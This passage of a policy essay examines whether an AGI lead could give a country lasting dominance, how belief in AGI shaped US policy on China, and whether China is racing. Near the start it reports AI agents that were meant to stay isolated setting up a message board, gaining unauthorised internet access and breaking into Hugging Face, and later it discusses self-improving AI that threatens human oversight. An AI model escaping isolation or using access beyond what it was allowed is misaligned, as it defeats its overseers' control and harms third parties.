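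Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, published a larger estimate in January 2026. It found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That figure is lower partly because some of the best open models were American. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace, and a two-month lead would equal less than two years. Both are far short of the gap in the Gulf War.

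These comparisons use models that the public can test. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own research, and nobody can distil a model without access to its answers. Today's small gap therefore doesn't show that a rival could keep up later. Stolen weights would also be less useful to a country with few chips, because it could run fewer copies.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that espionage would become much harder too. Once AI did all the research, no human would know the secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit, and stopping the AIs from leaking would be easy. The last claim now looks much too confident, because a company can't be sure its agents will keep its secrets if it can't keep them isolated. In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200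 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation set up a message board and gained unauthorised internet access before they broke into Hugging Face.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Anthropic's Mythos model impressed people with its cyber skills in spring 2026, but Graylin reports that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched it on new benchmarks. This shows how briefly a leading company may hold an advantage over a competitor with similar resources. Both companies are American, however, so it doesn't show that China could have done the same.

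### From better AI to a stronger army

Weapons take longer to build than software. James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House volume on the AGI race, imagines that an AGI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms. People would still have to set up and supply factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know things that others don't. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which would depend more on good government than on the AGI.

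Armed forces are slow to adopt even finished software. Graylin writes that the American military can take over 12 months to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that officers used a 20-month-old version of Claude to plan recent operations against Iran. In the table's example, an ordinary approval process would last for most of the time that the leader had a large advantage.

A government that thought it had eight months to secure its position would surely skip some of the paperwork. AI could also help to design the factories and direct their workers. But AI would have to speed up mining, construction and training as well as research, because the slowest of these would determine how quickly the leader could rearm.

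Cyberattacks avoid most of this problem because they need no new factories. They are the most plausible way for a short lead to matter, but defenders can use AI too, and Chan and colleagues think cyber defences could keep pace with the threats. A defender with worse AI might still lose, but Fearon points out that damage to a rival's military communications would usually be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with something more permanent.

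Coming second in AI may not matter much if industrial capacity limits what a country can do with it. According to Graylin, China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. If AGI's military value depended on how quickly a country could build things, China might gain more by copying an American AGI than the United States gained by developing it first.

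### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion without matching the leader's army. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. To dominate such a country, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all its nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against the ones that survived.

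A nuclear first strike would require thousands of steps to go right at once, against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores. Nobody could rehearse it realistically, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate how likely it was to work. Even without AGI, the weaker side could make the strike harder by using decoys or moving missile submarines into large inland lakes, and could get around a missile defence by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the leading country's cities, perhaps with shipments of drugs.

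Fearon's argument is strongest on the first strike, because a president who would lose several cities if the strike failed would want near certainty that it would work. It is weaker on timing. He acknowledges that countermeasures take time to build, and the danger would be greatest if the leading country exploited a weakness before its rival knew about it. He also concedes that an AGI able to control people's minds could defeat everything he proposes.

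Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas who wonder how people might defeat them. Fearon's answer to this kind of argument is that if AGI could have any power we can imagine, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

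Nuclear weapons also don't deter every kind of attack. Fearon expects AGI to help in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and in fights over territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. He mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A temporary lead could therefore have lasting consequences without giving anyone the world domination that Bostrom described.

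A rival could also stop the leader before it built AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this prospect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominance, another could sabotage its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think each side can already threaten the other's project, because data centres are large and vulnerable, and that this threat can deter both.

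For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI. They argue that such a project assumes China would not interfere while the United States built a machine that could rule it. They would rather the United States compete on chips and military AI, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and prepare to disable any project that threatened its survival. They believe in the power of superintelligence as firmly as Aschenbrenner does, but they doubt that a rival would let any country reach it alone.

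Sabotage is much less certain than nuclear retaliation. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but a rival might not know that an intelligence explosion had started, especially if it ran on existing data centres. The rival would then have only a few months to notice, decide and act, and its attack might still fail. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller adds that a state might not know who had sabotaged it, which would make it harder to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. So the threat of sabotage makes an attempt at dominance riskier, but it can't guarantee that the attempt will fail.

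### Who uses AI best

Some scholars think the argument overstates the importance of who builds the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading important technologies through their economies, whether or not they invented them. Germany led in advanced chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained far more ordinary engineers and used machine tools across its industries. A century later, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in electronics, but the United States used computers more widely.

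Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Jan Krikke writes in Asia Times that no single country or company ever owned electricity.

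Most businesses are still at an early stage of using AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Believers in AGI can reasonably reply that, unlike an electric motor, AGI might redesign the factory and could also train the staff. Ding's cases involve power that shifted over decades, so they don't show what would happen if one country got thirty years ahead in a year. But if progress speeds up only twofold or threefold, Ding's cases are probably a better guide to the future than the Gulf War is.

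### What would settle the question

Nobody can confirm in advance that dominance would last, but researchers can check whether the steps towards it are happening. Evidence on whether AI is speeding up research should come first. A randomised trial at an AI company could give some teams a newer model than others while keeping their chips and staff the same. If each extra point on the Epoch index repeatedly made research more than 15% more productive, the model by Cunningham and colleagues would predict a self-sustaining acceleration. If the gains stayed below that threshold as models improved, or if experiments needed ever more chips, the case for an intelligence explosion from software alone would be much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI, which would show whether the return to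 research is about 1.

America's lead would be growing only if Chinese developers stayed at least as many months behind while progress accelerated, counting the models that companies keep for internal use. Faster American research alone wouldn't show that. If Chinese developers kept matching those internal models within two or three months, America would have very little time to use its advantage. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War would start to look realistic if the lag grew from seven months to two years during an acceleration.

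The most important evidence would be military. The case for racing would be much stronger if one country gained a cyber capability that a well-prepared rival could neither match nor block for a year or more, or if it could reliably track every missile submarine despite decoys. If rivals found countermeasures within months, or if new weapons took years to reach the armed forces, even a very large lead in AI would probably end before it gave anyone lasting control.

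## Did belief in AGI shape American policy?

American talk of an AI race with China took off in 2017, after China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. For the next few years, most of the people who spread the idea of a race had more ordinary aims than AGI. Technology companies wanted less regulation, and some also wanted Pentagon money, while the Pentagon wanted the companies' help. If motives like these explain the whole race, belief in AGI has done little to drive it.

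### A race that didn't need AGI

Transformer gives the fullest account of these motives, drawing on *When the Chips are Down* (2026) by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. The paper traces how the industry used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

The Pentagon's push into AI did not require anyone to believe in AGI, because better drones and targeting software are useful whether or not a machine ever replaces an AI researcher. In 2019 Mark Esper, then secretary of defence, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the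 United States, and that whoever adopted new technology fastest would win wars. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, made similar arguments, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

The AI industry also used the race with China to argue against new laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times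 and brought it into every proposal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, companies first used the race to argue against regulation. Later they also used it to ask for subsidies, direct investment and export controls, on the grounds that their success was in the national interest. A company could want all of these without expecting to build a superintelligence.

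This is good evidence that the United States would have had some kind of AI race with China anyway, but weaker evidence that belief in AGI made no difference. Sam Altman made his pitch about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, so the idea was around from the start. People can also easily believe what they are selling. Wang had contracts to win, but he later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which takes the prospect of world domination seriously.

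Most of what a government does in an AI race makes sense whether it expects AGI in three years or only better software. Either way, it will want data centres, faster permits and military AI. A state programme to build AGI does suggest that a government expects AGI, because the programme would otherwise be pointless. Selling a rival the best chips suggests that it doesn't expect AGI soon, since the sale would be reckless if it did. Refusing to sell them reveals less, because a government might refuse only to stop China from building better missiles.

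### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress build AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and this one came first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest in a system that lets the government move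 orders to the front of a supplier's queue. If a power company and an AI project both wanted the same electrical transformer, for example, the AI project could get it first.

Despite its name, the proposal looks more like a very large purchase from existing companies than like the original Manhattan Project, which built secret laboratories and towns under army command. Reuters noted that the commission emphasised public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy (Martina and Tong, 2024). Neither of the two measures deals with keeping the system under control or protecting it from spies, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for putting the state in charge.

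The commission's definition of AGI has a more basic problem. It requires systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that equalled an ordinary person at everything would meet the first half of the definition and fail the second, which describes superintelligence. A programme to acquire AGI needs a definition that makes clear when it has succeeded. The wording also seems to have been unsettled. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, and *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a post on the report in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, both quoted the definition with "usurp" where the commission's published text now has "surpass".

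The chapter's evidence about China describes an ambitious rival with serious handicaps. Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, although the state had led more than $150 billion of investment in the industry since 2014 and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion. The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology. Three American companies had 67% of the world cloud computing market, and the three largest Chinese ones had about 8%. Engineers whom the *New York Times* interviewed in early 2024 thought Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said two years. Some analysts thought the best Chinese models had caught up with GPT-4 by that June, more than a year after OpenAI released it.

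The commission also had good reason to worry that China would use AI in war. It cited researchers who examined almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found 119 that directly concerned AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4% for command and control. The commission warned that the sample was small and predated ChatGPT. But buying drones and satellite software is ordinary modernisation, which armies pursue regardless of AGI.

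The chapter's closest example of a Chinese Manhattan Project is Project 596, which gave China the atomic bomb in 1964. Critics searched the whole report and found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended racing to it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The critics asked why the commission hadn't published solid evidence for this, if he had any. They compared his claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union, which had only a handful of long-range missiles, had more than the United States.

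They also found mistakes that someone familiar with AI would have caught. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and writes that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". Max Tegmark raised a more fundamental objection the day after the report was published, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

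Some readers who also feared a race thought parts of this criticism were unfair. They said that official Chinese statements from 2017 reveal little about what Beijing privately wants now, because almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. If China had decided to race, it had probably done so recently and wouldn't have announced it. They also thought the technical errors hardly mattered, because people can get the details of AI wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. The critics answered that a commission asking for a wartime effort should have had someone check the draft, and that its failure to produce evidence was itself informative.

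The critics are right about the published evidence, but its absence is weaker grounds for doubt here than in an ordinary report, because the commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. The briefing topics it names include Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from above, but not AGI. Those are only examples, so secret evidence is possible. It would be odd, though, for a commissioner to give the conclusion to Reuters if even a summary of the reasons had to stay secret. The chapter's slips matter less, because they don't bear on what China is doing. They do suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge reviewed the chapter, which is worrying in a document that recommends building the technology.

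### Where the recommendation came from and where it went

The commission could have got the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence from Aschenbrenner, as many people assume, since he published his essays in June 2024 and the commission's report was current to 11 October. But Gladstone AI writes in *America's Superintelligence Project* that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. If so, the commissioners could have picked it up from almost anyone. The comparison is also obvious, and Altman had used it in 2017.

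The commission's account of its work doesn't identify a source. It held six public hearings in 2024, none with AGI in the title, and heard 59 witnesses. The chapter relied on the February hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which Helberg chaired with Michael Wessel. One panel discussed the risks of Chinese information technology products. Another was called "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum", so the commission was already discussing a race, though one to modernise a military. A witness from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, submitted testimony on Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it and how China governs the technology.

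Helberg's public explanation was broader than the arguments in the literature on AGI. He told Martina and Tong that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This was true of steamships, and it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on AGI arriving soon. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which would probably gain from more government spending on AI. That is a possible motive, but the other eleven commissioners also voted for the report.

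The recommendation surprised people who work on AI policy. Hyperdimensional joked that it made all their phones light up at once. But the commission can only advise, and two of its members, Michael Kuiken and then vice chair Randall Schriver, were still making the case for the recommendation in February 2025, when Axios interviewed them for *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios noted a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration wanted much AI regulation.

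In Congress, talk of AGI spread further than the policies associated with it. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the machines were a form of AGI and that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He was promoting a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models, arguing that the government shouldn't send its data to China. Mentioning AGI made the speech more frightening, but the bill would have been the same without it, because sending data abroad is a sensible worry about any foreign software.

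America's most advanced models still come from competing private companies, and nothing like the commission's programme has replaced them. Schriver and Kuiken have since become chair and vice chair of the commission. Their *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights" and another on how it turns data into "Assets and Ammunition". None of the ten chapter titles mentions AGI, but neither did the title of the 2024 chapter, so the omission doesn't prove that the commissioners have lost interest.

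### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration's chip controls had much larger effects than the commission's recommendation. In October 2022, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The commission later judged that these controls, along with similar ones imposed by America's allies, had undercut China's ability to buy high-end chips and to make its own.

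Triolo most clearly supports the view that AGI was part of the reason. He writes in The Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022 policymakers came to fear that China might get to AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". In his account, the United States therefore adopted policies to help its own companies pursue AGI and to slow China down, and the October controls were meant to do the latter.

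Transformer gives a different chronology. It agrees that fear of AGI partly drove Biden's strategy of containment, but it says key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That growing concern can't explain a rule from October, but it could explain why the administration kept the controls and made them the centre of its policy. Both accounts could be true if a few officials had AGI in mind early and persuaded their colleagues once ChatGPT had made the idea easier to believe.

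The backgrounds of several people involved make this plausible. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, the key work on the controls goes back to a handful of people who overlapped at CSET and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and so had surely thought about AGI before ChatGPT. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, went on to advise the White House on technology. But there was another reason to support the controls, so even people who believed in AGI may not have acted on that belief.

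Matheny had also worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired. Many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it warned that the United States wasn't sufficiently prepared for competition with China. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. So an official commission had asked for an important part of the 2022 policy a year earlier, for conventional defence reasons.

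Money from the risk community went to some of the same institutions. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded both CSET and RAND. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Biden was president. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and one of the foundation's founders joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation also funds the publication Transformer, which therefore had little reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

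This network certainly gave people who worried about catastrophe access to officials, but it's much harder to show how they used it. CSET's published work on China is mostly about investment, staffing, procurement and chips, and much of it makes China's AI efforts look less impressive. In the commission's 2024 chapter, CSET researchers report that most of the Chinese government's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions", and that Huawei's new AI chip improved less than the company advertised. A foundation that wanted to frighten Washington about Chinese AGI could have funded researchers who made more alarming claims. Schmidt's own think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was also influential, and Transformer doesn't list it among Open Philanthropy's grantees.

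Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips because of the controls could still rent them. iFlytek, a voice recognition company on an American blacklist since 2019, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips, and Reuters found organisations linked to the Chinese state using restricted chips through Amazon and other cloud providers. Two years after the controls began, the commission wrote that the government still had no comprehensive authority to stop this. A rented chip is about as useful for training an AGI as one on site, so officials who were convinced that a few months could decide the future of the world would surely have tried hard to close this gap. They may have tried and lacked the legal power, because export rules cover goods that cross a border and these chips never did.

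By late 2024 the administration had proposed rules that would make cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposal fits a fear of AGI better than the original controls do, because it singles out the training of powerful general models. It also came after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with Transformer's chronology.

The same administration was also talking to China about the dangers of AI. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on the risks of advanced systems, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. If American officials thought AGI would give the winner lasting dominance, they were still willing to discuss its risks with China. They may have seen the controls and the talks as two ways of dealing with the same danger.

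Belief in AGI probably mattered most when officials weighed the drawbacks of the controls. Shortages slow Chinese AI now, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. The commission thought the controls had spurred Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. Chinese companies bought $42.5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment from abroad in 2023, far more than companies from any other country. Phenomenal World (2025) makes the stronger claim that the restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Someone who expects AGI within five years would accept a strong Chinese chip industry in fifteen years in exchange for slowing Chinese AI now. But if AGI is thirty years away, the same policy might give China a strong chip industry by the time AGI arrives.

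### Selling the American stack

The race continued when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, although his advisers disagreed about AGI. On his first day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model's success proved Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. The day after attending the inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

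In the summer the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". The plan called for cutting regulations, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws, and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. These measures would all help a country that expected AGI soon, but they would also help the technology industry whether or not AGI was near.

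Diffusion, the spread of American technology to other countries, set the new strategy apart. David Sacks wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack", the chips, data storage, models and software that companies need to use AI. He argued that selling chips to China would also give it less reason to make its own.

The commission's 2024 chapter, which recommended racing to AGI, also explains why this might work. Nvidia's chips come with software called CUDA, which about four million developers were using to train AI. Each new customer gives more developers a reason to learn CUDA, and developers who know CUDA need Nvidia's chips. Huawei is trying to build the same cycle around its chips and claimed 1.8 million developers in 2023. Programmers complained about bugs in Huawei's software, but they would have had to put up with them if American chips had been unavailable.

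Something similar had already happened with phones. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Google's Android operating system, and Huawei wrote an alternative that now runs on more than 900 million devices. Someone who expects a long commercial rivalry might conclude that America should keep selling to China, but someone who expects AGI within three years won't care which software Chinese programmers prefer in ten.

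In December 2025, Trump approved export licences for certain advanced chips, and former Biden officials protested at once. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) attributes the dispute mainly to differing views on timing. It says the critics' worries depend on superintelligence being imminent, and that without a clear path to it, strict controls might fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings also thought AI progress had plateaued, which now looks wrong given METR's later findings about Anthropic. The conditional argument still holds, but it now gives less support for selling the chips.

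The change of administration brought in officials with different connections as well as different beliefs about AGI. Biden's officials had listened to think tanks with ties to Open Philanthropy, and their chip policy matched Anthropic's views. Among Trump's advisers, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Nvidia, which called the export controls "misguided", gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did other companies. Phenomenal World argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn from hardware controls and were looking abroad for profits.

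In both administrations, people's beliefs about AGI tended to match their financial interests. Anthropic expects powerful AI soon and wants to keep chips from China, where it has competitors. Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Officials may have chosen their allies first and adopted those allies' opinions on AGI afterwards. The two strategies can also share personnel. Helberg, the commissioner who said that China was racing to AGI, became an under secretary of state in the administration that wanted to win by exporting.

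### What the belief changed

Belief in AGI almost certainly didn't start the American race with China. Companies and the Pentagon already had enough other reasons to compete in 2017, and the people who later took over the policy were just as keen to race, even though they dismissed imminent AGI.

Belief in AGI shaped the commission's wording but little else. The commissioners asked for AGI by name, but they gathered evidence about chips, cloud computing and drones, and the two measures they proposed would have suited any large industrial programme. The wording can still matter, because a claim that China is racing to AGI sounds more credible each time an official repeats it. Krishnamoorthi made much the same claim seven months after Helberg did, but there is no evidence that he got it from Helberg, and neither man's claim set off the crash programme that critics feared.

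Belief in AGI probably changed the form of the race under Biden. The best evidence is that chip policy loosened after officials who doubted that AGI was imminent took office. The argument over chip sales also depended so much on whether superintelligence was near that it would be hard to explain if AGI had been only a slogan.

The comparison between the two administrations would be more convincing if both had listened to the same companies. It also can't show how much of the 2022 policy depended on belief in AGI. Without that belief, the United States would probably still have kept some advanced chips from the Chinese army, because the National Security Commission on AI had already made a military case for tighter controls. But it might have been more willing to bargain over the controls, as Trump was, and less willing to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry as a result. The drafting papers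 from the summer of 2022 would help settle the question. If officials set the limits on chip performance with nuclear simulations and missile design in mind, AGI was a later justification. If they were already asking how much computing power it would take to train a system that could do most human work, then Triolo is right, and a few people's expectations about AGI had changed American policy before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

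## Is China racing to AGI, and would American belief make it race?

A country's companies can want AGI without its government racing for it. Beijing would be racing if it put reaching AGI first above its other uses for AI, and moved money, chips and people accordingly. Jacob Helberg said in 2024 that China was racing, but the commission he sat on published no evidence for it. Much more evidence is available now, and most of it suggests that the government wants AI used throughout the economy while a group of companies wants AGI, although official language began to change in the second half of 2026.

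### State plans

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set targets for industry size, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time, by 2030. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the fullest official blueprint since then, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative was modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into ordinary industries. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) gives its targets as 70% penetration of AI devices, agents and applications across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A factory that installs software to spot faulty parts helps to meet these targets, but a laboratory's three years of work on a secret model would not.

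The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions something like AGI when it says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national priority. The plan is much more definite about spreading AI through the economy. Yang Jianlei quotes its main passage on AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party theory journal 红旗文稿. The passage calls for China to use its data, complete range of industries and many possible applications to bring about a revolutionary leap in productivity.

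Chinese planners can therefore expect AI to transform the world without expecting a single machine to do it. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di thinks AI will disrupt the world economy at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. An American with that view would probably talk about AGI as well, but expecting such disruption doesn't require believing in AGI.

The plan uses the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which is usually translated as "AGI". *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and Yang uses the same word when he calls AI a general-purpose technology. A provincial official could read the plan as an instruction to look for a machine that rivals the human mind, or for AI that does many jobs, unlike a system that only recognises faces. Translating the phrase as "AGI" conveys only the first reading.

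An earlier statement is ambiguous in the same way. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It may have meant general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. But some Chinese institutions use the phrase for exactly what Americans mean by AGI, so the Politburo could have meant that instead.

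### Money and chips

Chinese companies have spent far less on AGI than American ones. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. Beijing was trying to supply computing power and data to small firms as well as large ones. It had also just passed a law that promised private businesses stronger rights, which made a government takeover of AI companies seem less likely.

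Low spending is weaker evidence that China isn't racing than it looks, because China couldn't buy all the chips it wanted. Yang concedes that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. These shortages may be why Chinese laboratories don't race now, and it is unclear what they would do with more chips.

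Beijing's use of the chips it has is more informative. A government desperate for AGI and short of chips would have a strong reason to pool them, since a hundred companies with a few thousand each can't train the largest models. But Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other areas, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology there, names efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Industry constraints and government policy both push developers that way, so it is unclear how much of this is choice.

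### What the laboratories want

The best evidence that anyone in China seeks AGI comes from the laboratories. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. By late 2026, some of their colleagues were also openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own development. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, called it a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea".

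"The Last AI Built by Humans", a preprint released in September by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, sorts self-improving systems into five levels, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Humans lead the work at the lower levels. At higher levels, the systems find their own weaknesses, decide how to fix them and eventually improve their method of improving. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London called the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense", because such a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, "nonsense" seems too strong, though humans still direct the research there.

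That preprint is partly about the rising cost of developing models, although its title sounds like a bid for superintelligence. A company with too few chips has an obvious reason to want AI that makes training cheaper, and it also has competitors to follow. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes a race between companies, with Chinese developers trying to close the gap after Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement.

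One observer, jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If he is right, they expect an extremely valuable product, but the case for a race between states also depends on belief in superintelligence.

The state does pay for some AGI research. Beijing's city government and the science ministry back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has *tongyong rengong zhineng* in its Chinese name. Its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. He thinks a true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, agrees. If they are right, China's robot factories may be a better route to AGI than America's data centres. Chinese spending on robots would then be partly spending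 on AGI, and Americans who count only chips would miss it. But governments often fund scientists with unusual theories, and a crash programme would be far larger than one institute.

China's laboratories could still shorten a state AGI programme if the party wanted one. The party could give orders to people who already want to build AGI, instead of recruiting a team and starting from theory as the Americans did for the Manhattan Project in 1942.

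### From steam engine to "intelligence explosion"

Official writing has mostly treated AI as a tool. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared it in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In June 2026 Yang wrote that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that people who believe such myths are liable to make strategic misjudgements.

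In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI was a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, explained that speed depends on home-grown technology, industry and applications. A week later, when OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, the same website carried 钟's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which retold Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the whole planet into paper clips. It concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI is never the answer.

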